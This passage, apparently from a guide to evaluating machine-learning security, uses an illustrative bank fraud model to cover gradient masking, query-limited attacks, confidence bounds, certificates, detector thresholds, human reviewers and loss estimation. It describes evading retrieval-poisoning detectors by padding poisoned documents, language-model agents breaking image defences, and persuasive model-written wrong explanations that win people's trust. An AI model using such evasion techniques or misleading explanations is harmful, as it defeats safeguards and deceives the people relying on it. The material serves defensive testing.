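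The most common mistake at this stage is to stop testing too soon, especially when the people testing a defence also designed it. A report that describes no attack specific to the defence and no failed attempts suggests that the testers did not try very hard. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, recommends stating the resources an attacker who knows the defence would need to break it. For example, an assessor learns more from "two specialists broke it in four days" than from "robust".

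Breaking defences may take less of specialists' time in future. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published image defences on their own. Their agent broke 75% of the defences that resembled homework exercises but only 13% of those with real research code. With a stronger language model, the figures were 54% and 21%. These results are from March 2025. Language models have since become much better at programming, so attackers, and testers using the same tools, could probably break more of these defences today.

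### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences make the gradient useless to a white-box attacker, often without the developer intending it, but the input changes that fool the model still exist. *REGroup* (2020) lists three ways the gradient can become useless: it shrinks almost to nothing, it disappears, or random noise swamps it.

Several results should make a tester suspicious:

- A query attack does more damage than a white-box attack, as happened with the two models trained against few-pixel changes.
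- An attack built on a copy without the defence works better than one built on the real model.
- Accuracy rises when the attacker may make larger changes, as it did with the ballot classifier.
- Success keeps climbing as the tester adds more steps.

Zhang and colleagues also describe two direct checks. In the first, the tester plots the model's loss around an input along two directions, one leading to a known adversarial example and the other chosen at random. An attack can follow a smooth slope, but the defended classifier's plot was full of spikes, which mostly vanished when the researchers switched off the random noise.

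The second check tests the attack on a model with planted weaknesses. The tester replaces the model's last layer and retrains it so that every input is guaranteed to have a harmful change nearby, then runs the attack from the defence's original evaluation. An effective attack should find a harmful change every time. This one found one for only 60% of inputs, so its failures on the real model were weak evidence of robustness.

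The defence's designers also offered evidence from attacks with no limit on how much they could change the image. These attacks produced patterns that looked like the target class, so an attack aimed at "cat" drew something like a cat. Robust models often behave this way, but the behaviour doesn't prove that a model is robust, because this one showed it and was still easy to fool.

The REGroup evaluation followed the usual practice of adding attacks that don't need a gradient. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that gradient masking is a matter of degree, while most tests for it give a yes or no, so a pass doesn't rule out a partly misleading gradient. The problem is more basic for fraud models built from decision trees. A tree's score changes in jumps and stays flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack on such a model would find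 nothing, making the model look extremely robust. The tester has to search by trial and error or use methods designed for trees.

### Black-box tests with a query limit

The assessor needs to know the white-box worst case and also what a thief could do through the bank's app with 20 stolen accounts and three tries on each. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) says that researchers have hardly explored adaptive attacks under black-box access and often neglect how many queries an attack needs. It also shows that adaptive attacks can bypass leading defences that disguise the scores a model returns. A bank that relies on such a defence should test it with adaptive attacks.

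To estimate this thief's chances more fairly, a tester should let the attacker train a substitute model on whatever data an outsider could plausibly get, prepare the payments in private, and then make 60 tries on a full copy of the bank's system, including its account freezes. Allowing 10,000 queries would overstate the thief's chances, while allowing only 60 with no preparation would understate them, because a real thief could practise first. The tester should count each such campaign as one trial, because the attacker learns from each try and so the 60 tries aren't independent.

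If the success rate is still climbing when the attacker runs out of queries, the query limit is providing much of the protection, and the result holds only while the bank can stop thieves from getting more accounts. A tester can measure how much the limit protects by repeating the campaigns with 40 and 100 accounts.

### Plotting success against budget

A single success rate depends on the budget the tester chose. Suppose the bank compares two payment models and counts how many fields of a payment the thief changes (illustrative figures):

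| Fields changed | Attacks that succeed on model A | Attacks that succeed on model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 3% | 8% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 13% |
| 4 | 85% | 18% |

Model A would look better in a test that changed at most two fields, but a thief might be able to change the amount, the recipient and the time, which is three. Gmail's file router behaved like model A after adversarial training.

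Cinà and colleagues recommend such curves for this reason. They warn against comparing models by the area under the curve, because a model that makes more ordinary errors does worse even before any attack. Besides the size of a change, the budget can be the number of queries, an option suggested in the HEART library, and the bank could use stolen accounts or euros.

Plotting the attack's success rate against the attacker's budget, meaning how much they may change the input, helps to check the test. With no changes allowed, the success rate should equal the model's ordinary miss rate, and it should never fall as the budget grows. Some attack programs return the last change they tried instead of the best one, which can produce a dip. In image tests, the success rate should also reach nearly 100% once the attacker can replace the whole picture.

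### Reporting the uncertainty

Suppose the tester makes 300 independent attacks and all of them fail. The true success rate $p$ could still be above zero. The chance of 300 failures in a row is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 independent attacks all fail is about 5%. A true rate above 1% would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound. To support a claim that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, the tester needs about 3,000 trials with no successes.

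Now suppose that 12 attacks out of 200 succeed. The best estimate $\hat p$ is 6%. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $n = 200$ trials and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the range is about 3.5% to 10%. The bank's 10 successes in 40 frauds give a much wider range, from 14% to 40%. A tester who starts with 1,000 typical payments may have very few frauds, so collecting the frauds first is better.

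These calculations assume independent trials. If the 300 failed attacks were ten variations on each of 30 frauds, and the variations always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested filters that screen retrieved documents for poison, using 40 questions per document collection and running each question with five random seeds. Because the seeds produced nearly the same documents, the 200 results per collection contained little more information than 40 would have. They therefore calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions, keeping each question's five results together.

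A small spread across repeated runs can also be mistaken for precision. The broken image defence had a final robust accuracy of about 11%, with a spread of 2.4 points over ten runs. That spread mostly reflects the random noise in the defence. The test used only 100 pictures, so the uncertainty from sampling is larger, with an interval of roughly 6% to 19%. Repeated runs are still worth doing. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, recommends reporting the average and spread of several runs, along with how the defended model behaves when it isn't under attack.

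These intervals apply only to the attacks the tester tried and to inputs like those in the sample. Running AutoAttack against the same defence on 10,000 pictures would have given an interval of about 61% to 63%, but robust accuracy against the adaptive attack would still have been about 11%. An assessor should therefore name the attack types and write "none of 300 attacks of these types succeeded, so we are 95% confident that their success rate on similar payments is below 1%".

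### What a certificate proves

A certificate does cover attacks that nobody has tried, within limits. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among noisy copies of an input, certifies a radius $r$ around that input:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $p_1$ is a cautiously low estimate of the share of copies that get the winning answer, and $p_2$ is a cautiously high estimate of the share that get the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the shares are 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.32. No change smaller than that alters the smoothed model's answer unless the estimates are wrong, which has a small chance of happening.

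The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If the attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 0.32 allows a change of only 0.006 to each, or about 1.5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. RobustBench allows 8 steps. The certificate therefore doesn't cover most of the attacks in the usual test, because the test limits the change to each value rather than the combined change.

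Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove the general version of this point, but their main objection is about what a certificate means. A certificate shows that the model would give the same answer to every input within the radius, but not that the answer is right or that the input is genuine. A thief may disguise a fraud so well that it scores 0.2, and a certificate could then show that small changes would leave the score below 0.8. In the extreme case they give, a classifier that returns the same answer for everything would receive a certificate on every input without protecting anyone.

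Researchers avoid this problem in tests because they know the correct answers and can count the inputs that are both correct and certified, but nobody knows the correct answer when a new payment arrives. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the most useful signal in live use is a missing certificate, which shows that an input may lie close to the model's decision boundary. They would show certificates only to trusted staff, since an attacker who learns the radius can skip the inputs within it.

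They also worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade organisations to drop other controls. Standard certificates don't cover rotated images, backdoors or stolen models. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think false confidence could outweigh the benefit. They base this concern on how researchers describe certificates, and did not measure how buyers react to them.

An organisation can avoid much of this by reporting the radius, how it measures distance, and the share of test inputs for which the model's prediction is both correct and certified. Within those limits, a certificate is stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks. It would help the bank less, because there is no natural way to measure the distance between two payments.

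### Bounding the risk from training data

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, offer a way to bound adversarial risk without running attacks or setting aside test data. Their main example is a model that predicts a range for some quantity, and it makes an error when the true value falls outside the range. The method has four steps:

1. The user defines an attack region around each training example, containing everything an attacker could turn it into.
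2. The user trains the model, with or without some points from these regions as extra examples.
3. The user counts the training examples whose attack region lies partly outside the predicted range. The count $s$ also includes examples that touch the edge of the range, because they show how closely the model has fitted its data.
4. The user enters $s$, the number of examples $N$ and a chosen confidence level into a formula, which returns a lower and an upper bound on the adversarial risk.

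As $N$ grows, both bounds approach $s/N$. They cover every attack in the attack region, including those nobody has thought of. Enlarging the region in stages and recalculating the bounds gives a curve of risk against attack strength.

Campi and colleagues tried this on data from a small remote-controlled aircraft that NASA flew into stalls. They trained a model on 1,350 measurements from 12 flights to predict the aircraft's lift, and treated ordinary differences between flights as the attacks.

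| | Ordinary training | Training with 15 extra points per example |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the predicted range | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Examples counted ($s$) | 108 | 14 |
| Bounds on adversarial risk | 4.8% to 12.0% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Estimate from four other flights | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The bounds hold with 99.99% confidence, and both estimates from the other flights fall inside them. This is only a rough check, because the researchers multiplied the error rate on the other flights by four, which they say overstates the risk in one way and understates it in another.

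The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The training examples must be independent draws from the same source as future cases. Training must solve a convex problem, meaning one in which any solution that can't be improved by small adjustments is the best overall. Neural networks and most collections of decision trees don't meet this condition. Cases must almost never fall exactly on the model's boundary, which is harder to ensure when the output is a label such as "fraud" than when it is a quantity. Campi and colleagues expect newer theory to extend the method to more classifiers, but they haven't proved this.

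The bank would fail the first assumption as well, because thieves change their behaviour when the bank changes its model. A further result allows future cases to come from a different source if the user can state how far it may differ from the old one. In a simulated example, the bound was 21%, while the two shifts that the researchers tried produced risks of 7% and 12%. The bank cannot reliably estimate how much thieves will change their behaviour. It would also have to describe every possible disguise in the attack region, because the bound does not cover any that the bank leaves out.

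### Detectors at their operating point

Developers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen honest case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but risky for judging one in use.

Suppose the bank holds only payments that score 0.8 or more. Its legitimate payments all score around 0.1 and its frauds around 0.95. A thief then finds a way to disguise the frauds that lowers all their scores to 0.6. They still score above all the legitimate payments, so the AUROC is still 1, but the bank now releases every fraud.

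Kumar and Sahaym found nearly this result with their own detector, which screened a collection of medical texts for poisoned documents and at first caught all of them. The poisoned documents were unusually short, so the researchers padded them to a normal length with meaningless shuffled words.

| Result after padding | Value |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.953 |
| Poison missed at the threshold in use | 98.6% |
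| Poison missed at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean documents | 32.1% |

The detector had learned to treat short documents as suspicious. Padding the poison pushed its scores below the threshold, but most stayed above the clean documents' scores, so the detector's AUROC would not have revealed the collapse. When the researchers removed document length from the detector's inputs, it missed only 2.6% of the padded poison. A different kind of model with the same inputs missed none. The collapse was therefore a fault in one detector.

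A detector can also catch most attacks by rejecting most inputs, including legitimate ones. On financial documents, one published filter missed only 0.9% of the poisoned documents but rejected 66.5% of the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published tests of such defences and found that 12 lacked a false-alarm rate at the threshold used, including the test of Mohanty and colleagues' three-layer defence.

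Their own experiments were small, and they rebuilt most of the filters themselves. An error in an earlier draft made one of these filters appear to reject most clean documents, so the figures for individual products need checking against the original software. The problem with AUROC doesn't depend on those figures, because it follows from how the score works.

A tester should report the miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, and also the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate such as 5%. If only the first miss rate is high, a new threshold may help. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the poison with ordinary medical prose, resetting the threshold from the scores of clean documents cut the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% but rejected another 1.5% of clean documents. When they also removed the target question from the poison, the AUROC fell to 0.503, which is close to chance, so no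 change of threshold could have fixed the detector.

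## When a wrong output becomes a wrong decision

An attack that fools a model produces a wrong output, such as a fraud score of only 0.3 for a fraudulent payment. The bank loses money only if a rule or a person accepts that score and the payment goes out. Attack tests usually stop at the wrong output. How often a wrong output leads to a wrong decision depends largely on whether a person reviews the case and what that person can see.

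### Where the reviewer stands

When no one reviews the model's output, that output becomes the decision. The illustrative bank handles payments below its threshold this way, so only a fixed rule, such as a cap on first payments to a new recipient, can still stop a fraud the model misses.

When the model ranks cases for review, people look at the top of the list. If a customs service opens the 5% of consignments with the highest scores (an illustrative share), nobody looks at a smuggler's container that ranks just below the cutoff. When a hospital uses a model to prioritise its scans, a radiologist eventually reads every one, so a wrong rank only delays the reading. A delay of hours matters a great deal for a stroke and much less for a slow-growing tumour.

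It is easy to give the bank's analysts credit for stopping frauds that never reach them. Suppose 25% of disguised frauds score below 0.8, and analysts catch 90% of the frauds they review (illustrative figures). An assessor might multiply 25% by the analysts' 10% miss rate and report 2.5%. But the analysts never see those payments, so the answer is still 25%. If the bank also sent them a random 4% of low-scoring payments, the figure would fall only to 24.1%. (Random checks are still worth having, because they show the bank what its model misses.)

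When the model advises someone who sees the same input, the attack succeeds only if that person accepts the wrong answer. A radiologist who sees a tumour on a scan can overrule a model that classifies the scan as clear. This protects the patient if the attacker's changes to the pixels are too slight for a person to notice, because the tumour is still visible. It doesn't help if the attacker has erased the tumour, because the radiologist is then reading the same altered scan.

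### The probability of damage

The probability of damage, one of the two factors in operational risk, covers the middle of this chain. Klemenc and Trittenbach split it into the chance that an attack fools the model and the chance that nobody detects an attack that has done so:

$$P^{\text{dam}} = P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{undetected} \mid \text{success})$$

(Their paper labels the last factor "Probability of Detection", but it is the chance of escaping detection.)

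The condition in that last factor can change the answer a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all altered scans fool the model and reviewers overlook 30% of all altered scans. Multiplying these rates gives a 15% probability of damage. But skilful alterations may fool both the model and the reviewers, so reviewers might overlook 50% of the scans that fool the model and only 10% of the rest. The probability of damage is then 25%.

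The direct way to estimate it is to attack many inputs, show a reviewer each altered input that fooled the model, and count the ones that get past both. Klemenc and Trittenbach consider this sound but slow, because the reviewer has to start again for every new model or attack. Their own estimator takes less of the reviewer's time:

1. Collect inputs of the kind an attacker would start from. For a filter that blocks copyrighted pictures, these are copyrighted pictures.
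2. Run every attack that the attacker could plausibly use on each input, and keep the smallest change that fools the model. If no attack works, the input counts as zero.
3. Show people a sample of altered inputs, record which ones they catch, and fit a curve $\Psi$ that gives the chance that a change of a given size escapes notice.
4. Read each smallest change $d_i$ off the curve, add up the chances, and divide by the number of inputs $N$, including those that counted as zero.

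$$\hat P^{\text{dam}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\ d_i<\infty} \Psi(d_i)$$

Suppose changes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps fool the model on four of five pictures, respectively, and no change fools it on the fifth. If changes of those sizes escape notice 95%, 90%, 60% and 20% of the time, the estimated rate of attacks that succeed unnoticed is $(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.20 + 0)/5 = 0.53$. The attack success rate, which ignores whether anyone notices the change, is 80%.

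The estimator uses the smallest change because an attacker who can't consult the reviewer has to guess what the reviewer will notice, and a smaller change seems safer. Klemenc and Trittenbach also assume that the curve depends on the application, not the particular model, so a hospital could fit it once and reuse it each time it retrains its model. They sketch a fit based on only 30 samples, which would give a rough curve. Their proof that the estimator is right on average assumes the true curve is known.

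### Results on four image classifiers

Klemenc and Trittenbach tested the method on 200 CIFAR-10 images with one undefended model and three hardened ones. They used three attacks at eight budgets each.

| Model | Probability of damage | Fooled by changes up to 2 steps | Fooled by changes up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.76 | 70% | 100% |
| Engstrom | 0.44 | 16% | 48% |
| Rice | 0.43 | 20% | 42% |
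| Carmon | 0.33 | 13% | 33% |

A buyer who tested at 2 steps would prefer the Engstrom model to the Rice model, but testing at 8 steps would reverse that preference. The probability of damage avoids the choice of a threshold by taking every size into account. It puts the Rice model ahead by 0.01, which is a tie on 200 pictures. The gap between the models is 8 pictures at one threshold and 12 at the other, so the reversal shows how a fixed threshold can mislead a buyer but is weak evidence that the two models really differ.

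Klemenc and Trittenbach had no real detector and did not show the altered pictures to people, so they assumed that a reviewer is about as sensitive to changes as the average model. For each size of change, they set the chance of escaping notice to one minus the four models' average attack success rate.

With this substitute, a model's value is the chance that the smallest change that fools it on one of its pictures is smaller than a result drawn at random from all four models. If two results are drawn at random from the same pool, either is equally likely to be the smaller, so the four values have to average about 0.5, and here they average 0.49. Four much stronger models would also average about 0.5, as long as a large enough change still fooled them, so the average doesn't measure how strong the models are.

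So 0.33 only ranks the Carmon model against the other three. It doesn't mean that a third of attacks on the model would cause damage. Adding another weak model to the comparison would lower the Carmon model's value without making it safer, so a vendor could improve its model's score by choosing weak competitors.

### When larger changes are no easier to notice

Even with a real reviewer instead of the substitute, the estimator would depend on larger changes being easier to notice. This is roughly true for slight changes to a photograph's pixels, but even in images the kind of change can matter more than its size.

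*CT-GAN* (2019) trained neural networks to add lung tumours to CT scans and to remove them. For comparison, it also used software to paste in tumours cut from other patients' scans. Both methods altered a small cube of the scan. A radiologist examined 20 scans, knowing that some were fake, and identified all ten pasted tumours but also called three real tumours fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had a different grain from the tissue around them. The networks' tumours had neither fault, and 70% of them deceived radiologists who were looking for fakes. Only one radiologist took the pasting test, but the difference in detection is large.

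Nobody looks at the bytes of an email attachment, so a change of any size goes unnoticed. The probability of damage therefore equals the success rate of an attacker with no limit on the size of the change, unless another control, such as Gmail's signature check, stops the file for an unrelated reason. For the adversarially trained versions of Gmail's file router, a test that allowed only small changes would have greatly underestimated this probability.

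A large change to a payment can be harder to notice than a small one. Suppose banks look more closely at payments of €10,000 or more. If a thief lowers a payment from €10,000 to €9,990, the change is tiny, but fraud teams know to look for it. Lowering the payment to €4,000 is a much larger change, but it makes the payment look more ordinary.

An assessor can keep the formula without using the size. The bank would run successfully disguised payments through its real rules, analysts and customer calls, and count how many it pays out without noticing. Klemenc and Trittenbach found this direct method slow, but much of a bank's checking is automatic, so only the payments that reach a person take up anyone's time. The result needs confidence bounds, like any other success rate.

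The bank also has to set a deadline for detection. A customer who complains two weeks later has detected the fraud, but the money may be gone. When the bank estimates the probability of damage, it should give full credit only to detection that happens before the money becomes unrecoverable.

### Radiologists and altered images

Most of the experiments on human reviewers come from radiology. Some test whether the reader notices that an image is fake, and others record what the reader would diagnose. The results can differ, because a reader may diagnose correctly from an altered image without suspecting anything, or notice something odd and still accept what the image shows.

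In *CT-GAN*, three radiologists with two to seven years of experience read 80 lung scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients who had a tumour added to their scans, and missed it in 90% of those who had a tumour erased from theirs. The only abnormality anyone reported was some noise where a tumour had been. The radiologists thought that a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, so these errors would have led to action. The altered scans also fooled a prize-winning cancer-screening model in 56 of 60 cases.

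The researchers then warned the radiologists and gave them 20 more scans. The attack still succeeded for 70% of added tumours and 90% of removed ones, and the radiologists now mistook some real tumours for fakes. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few scans, but the warning evidently did little to help with removals, since the altered scans no longer showed the tumour.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, did something similar with mammograms. Their altered images reversed an AI model's diagnosis in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. Removing signs of cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, and adding them worked in 209 of 319. Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them fake, was real. Afterwards they studied 100 real images beside the altered versions and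 took the test again with new images.

| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Training helped two readers spot more fakes, but one of them then recognised fewer than half of the real images. The least experienced reader got worse at spotting fakes. Extra time didn't obviously help, since the two readers who spent longest on the tests had the lowest overall scores.

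The formula needs the readers' miss rate for the particular images that fooled the model, which Zhou and colleagues don't report. Multiplying the model's 69.1% failure rate by the readers' overall miss rates before training (29% to 71%) gives 20% to 49%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the probability of damage. The readers also worked with reduced-resolution images and didn't make a diagnosis.

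#### Newer image generators

The 2019 and 2021 attackers had to train their own networks on medical images. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two general-purpose image generators, one from the GPT family and one from the Gemini family, and gave them findings from real radiology reports. Four radiologists spotted 45.0% of the 1,280 synthetic X-rays and wrongly flagged 7.6% of 320 real ones. They spotted 56.1% of the images generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those that started from another person's normal X-ray.

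RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) announced a study with a larger group of readers. It included 17 radiologists from 12 centres and 264 images, half of them synthetic, according to Iversen's *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds* (2026). Particle.news' *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a news summary, reports that only 41% of the readers suspected fakes before anyone mentioned them. Once they knew about the fakes, they judged about 75% of the images correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%.

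JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* adds that the readers' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images. But a diagnosis counts as accurate if it matches what the picture shows. If an attacker put a fake fracture into a patient's file, even a radiologist who read the image perfectly would treat an injury the patient didn't have.

The detection rates are probably higher than they would be in daily hospital work. At least half of the images in these tests were fake, and for most of the judgements the readers knew that they were looking for fakes. In a hospital, fakes would be rare and nobody would be looking for them. However, hospital radiologists can consult earlier scans and clinical notes, which Zhou and colleagues expect would expose an image made from scratch.

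### Trust, explanations and deadlines

None of those experiments measured whether a model's wrong advice changed the reader's mind. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) came closer in *When AI Persuades*. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, along with an AI's answer and a written explanation. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, with explanations that a language model had written to make them sound plausible. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

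| Ratings | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based mainly on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Based mainly on the person's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |

Participants relied on the explanation in about 65% of all ratings, and in those ratings they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. They did better on easy questions and when they knew the subject. In medicine they trusted the wrong answers more.

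Trust in right and wrong answers was almost the same in the top row, but across all reasons it was nearly 0.4 points higher for right answers. People also gave their reason after reading the answer, so those who spotted a mistake may have cited their own knowledge instead of the explanation. That would leave mostly unspotted mistakes in the explanation group and make explanations look more deceptive than they were.

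The participants came from a US university and an online marketplace for small jobs, and they rated their trust but made no decisions. Fan and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound for more complex settings, but the results don't establish this for professionals, who may know the subject better and have to answer for their mistakes.

The most convincing explanations cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone. Many assistants already write this way, perhaps including the one that summarises payment recipients for the bank's analysts. Fan and colleagues suggest automatically checking every citation and figure and marking any that the system can't verify. They haven't tested this, but it would at least give the analyst something to look at besides the prose.

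#### How reliance changes from case to case

In the position paper *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis* (2025), the same three researchers had already argued that tests of attacks neglect the people who use the model. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found nine that dealt with human factors in any depth.

One framework treats a person's reliance on a model as a level that rises after good advice and falls after bad advice. The person accepts the model's output while reliance is above a threshold and decides alone when it is below. In a simulation of ten consecutive cases, the model was right 80% of the time and the person was right 90% of the time. Two attacks did more damage than any larger number, because frequent errors made the simulated person stop listening to the model.

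No real people took part, and the result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the simulated person judges the quality of the advice after every case. A bank analyst may wait weeks to learn whether a released payment was fraudulent, so his reliance could stay high through a long run of attacks. The second is that the attack never fools the person directly. In *CT-GAN*, the altered scans fooled the radiologists, and the position paper itself cites 2018 work by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues on images that fool both models and people who have limited time to look.

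The simulation is still a useful warning for anyone planning a test. If the bank plants a disguised fraud in every second case, its analysts will soon become suspicious, and the test will overstate how well they catch disguised fraud when it is rare.

Deadlines probably make reviewers more dependent on the model. The position paper cites earlier findings that people tend to follow AI advice when they have to decide quickly and check it more when they have longer, but its own simulations don't vary the deadline. The readers in *CT-GAN* spent about ten minutes on each scan, and those in Zhou and colleagues' study took as long as they thought reasonable. An analyst with two minutes per payment could do worse than any of them, but these studies don't show by how much. To find out, the bank would have to plant a few disguised frauds in an ordinary day's queue.

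### When a reviewer is an independent check

A reviewer helps most when he has information the attacker hasn't altered. In *CT-GAN*, the radiologists and the screening model agreed closely, but nearly all of them were wrong on the altered scans. They agreed because they had read the same false images, so their agreement wasn't evidence that they were right. The three language models that repeated poisoned text likewise agreed because they had read the same retrieved passages.

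Whether a check is independent also depends on the attacker. A phone call to the customer works well against a thief who has stolen the account, provided the analyst uses a number that the thief couldn't have changed. The call is much weaker if the thief has talked the customer into making the payment, because the customer may confirm it. It isn't an independent check at all if a gang opened the account, because the analyst is then calling the gang.

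| Check | What the reviewer learns that the model didn't know | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst rereads the payment record | Nothing | Any false entry in the record |
| Analyst calls the customer | The customer's own account | A deceived customer, or a gang that owns the account |
| Radiologist compares an earlier scan | How the patient looked before | A fake that resembles new disease, or tampering with both scans |
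| Customs officer opens the container | What is inside | Any container that the model ranked too low to open |

A second reviewer with the same information can help if the two make different mistakes. The four radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues agreed only slightly about which of the X-rays based on a real image were fake. If two readers worked independently and each spotted 34% of the fakes, between them they would spot about 56%. They would also wrongly flag about 15% of real images, up from about 8% for one reader. A second reader cannot find a tumour that an attacker has removed without a trace.

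Even reviewers with good information may repeat the model's error if they see its answer first. A hospital can measure this by giving two similar groups of radiologists the same scans, altered so that the model misses a tumour that is still visible, and showing the model's answer to only one group. Suppose the group without the answer misses 20% of the tumours and the group with it misses 55%. The model's answer caused the extra 35 percentage points. The hospital could then have radiologists write down a first opinion before they see the model's answer, and repeat the test to find out how much the difference shrinks and how much longer reading each scan takes.

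## Estimating the loss from a successful attack

The probability of damage measures only how often an attempted attack ends in harm, and the size of that harm varies enormously. A thief who finds a way past the payment model may take €800 once, or may repeat the attack thousands of times before anyone notices.

The methods companies use to estimate losses from ordinary security incidents also work here. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) splits risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. The frequency is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt causes harm, which for the bank is the probability of damage. The size includes primary losses that come directly from the event, such as the stolen money, and secondary losses that come from the reactions of customers, regulators and others. Secondary losses don't follow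 every event, so each needs its own probability, but when they do occur they are often larger than the primary losses.

### The procedure

1. List the actions that a wrong output can trigger. A wrong score at the bank can release a fraudulent payment, hold an honest one or freeze a customer's account. Estimate each separately, because the harms have little in common.
2. Estimate the harm per decision. For a released fraud, this is the amount of the payment.
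3. Count the decisions affected. An attack may work on one payment or on every payment of a certain kind.
4. Estimate how long the attacker can continue before the bank discovers the attack and stops it.
5. Subtract whatever the bank can reverse. It may recover a transfer within hours, but a hospital can't undo an unnecessary operation.
6. Add the secondary costs, including the cost of working without the model while engineers repair it.

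For one kind of action, the steps combine into a formula:

$$\text{Loss} = n \times d \times h \times (1-r) + \sum_j q_j S_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong decisions a day, $d$ the number of days until the bank stops the attack, $h$ the harm per decision and $r$ the share recovered. Each secondary cost $S_j$ occurs with probability $q_j$. If staff stop some frauds after the model has released them, the assessor can count this in the probability of damage or in $r$, but not in both.

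| Figure | Where to get it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per decision | Closed fraud cases | Using the average payment instead of the average fraud |
| Decisions affected | Number of payments that fit the pattern, and accounts a gang could control | Assuming that each attack works once |
| Time until discovery | Dates of the first fraud and the bank's response in past cases | Forgetting the attacks that nobody has discovered |
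| Share recovered | Records of recalled and repaid transfers | Including honest customers' mistakes |
| Secondary costs | Past invoices, staff hours and fines | Entering zero because the figure is uncertain |

Recovery rates need particular care because less money may be recovered after an attack than after an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay it voluntarily or under a court order. A criminal may already have laundered the money or moved it to a country that won't cooperate, so the same error can cost orders of magnitude more.

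Where records are missing, the assessor can ask the fraud team for estimates, since the FAIR Institute allows any source of data. Its model also works for harm that isn't financial. For example, a hospital could report the expected number of delayed cancer diagnoses next to the financial loss, without putting a price on the delays.

Industry totals are much less useful. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites $33.41 billion in worldwide card-fraud losses for 2024, but that total doesn't show how much of the fraud involved a manipulated model or how much one successful attack cost.

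#### A realistic success rate

The loss estimate also depends on the attack success rate, which can change greatly with how a tester handles impossible records. Zeng and colleagues attacked models that predict fraud or loan default. In one version, the attack could change any field, and they then threw out the records that broke the rules of the data, such as the formula linking a loan's size to its instalments. In another, the attack had to obey those rules while it searched, and could change only the fields that an applicant controls.

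On loans from the US platform Lending Club, the first version of the attack produced an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the model's answer, while the second produced 2,832 with the same perturbation budget. Most of the first version's records were ones no applicant could submit, because nothing in its design discouraged them. An assessor who relied on the first version's result would underestimate the loss from a competent attacker by a factor of more than 700.

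The correction can also have the opposite effect. On a dataset of online payments, making the attack obey the data's rules increased the number of successes, but restricting it to the fields a fraudster controls suppressed them. A tester therefore needs to apply both restrictions during the attack. These white-box attacks used the model's parameters, so a fraudster without access to them would probably succeed less often.

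### A month of payment fraud

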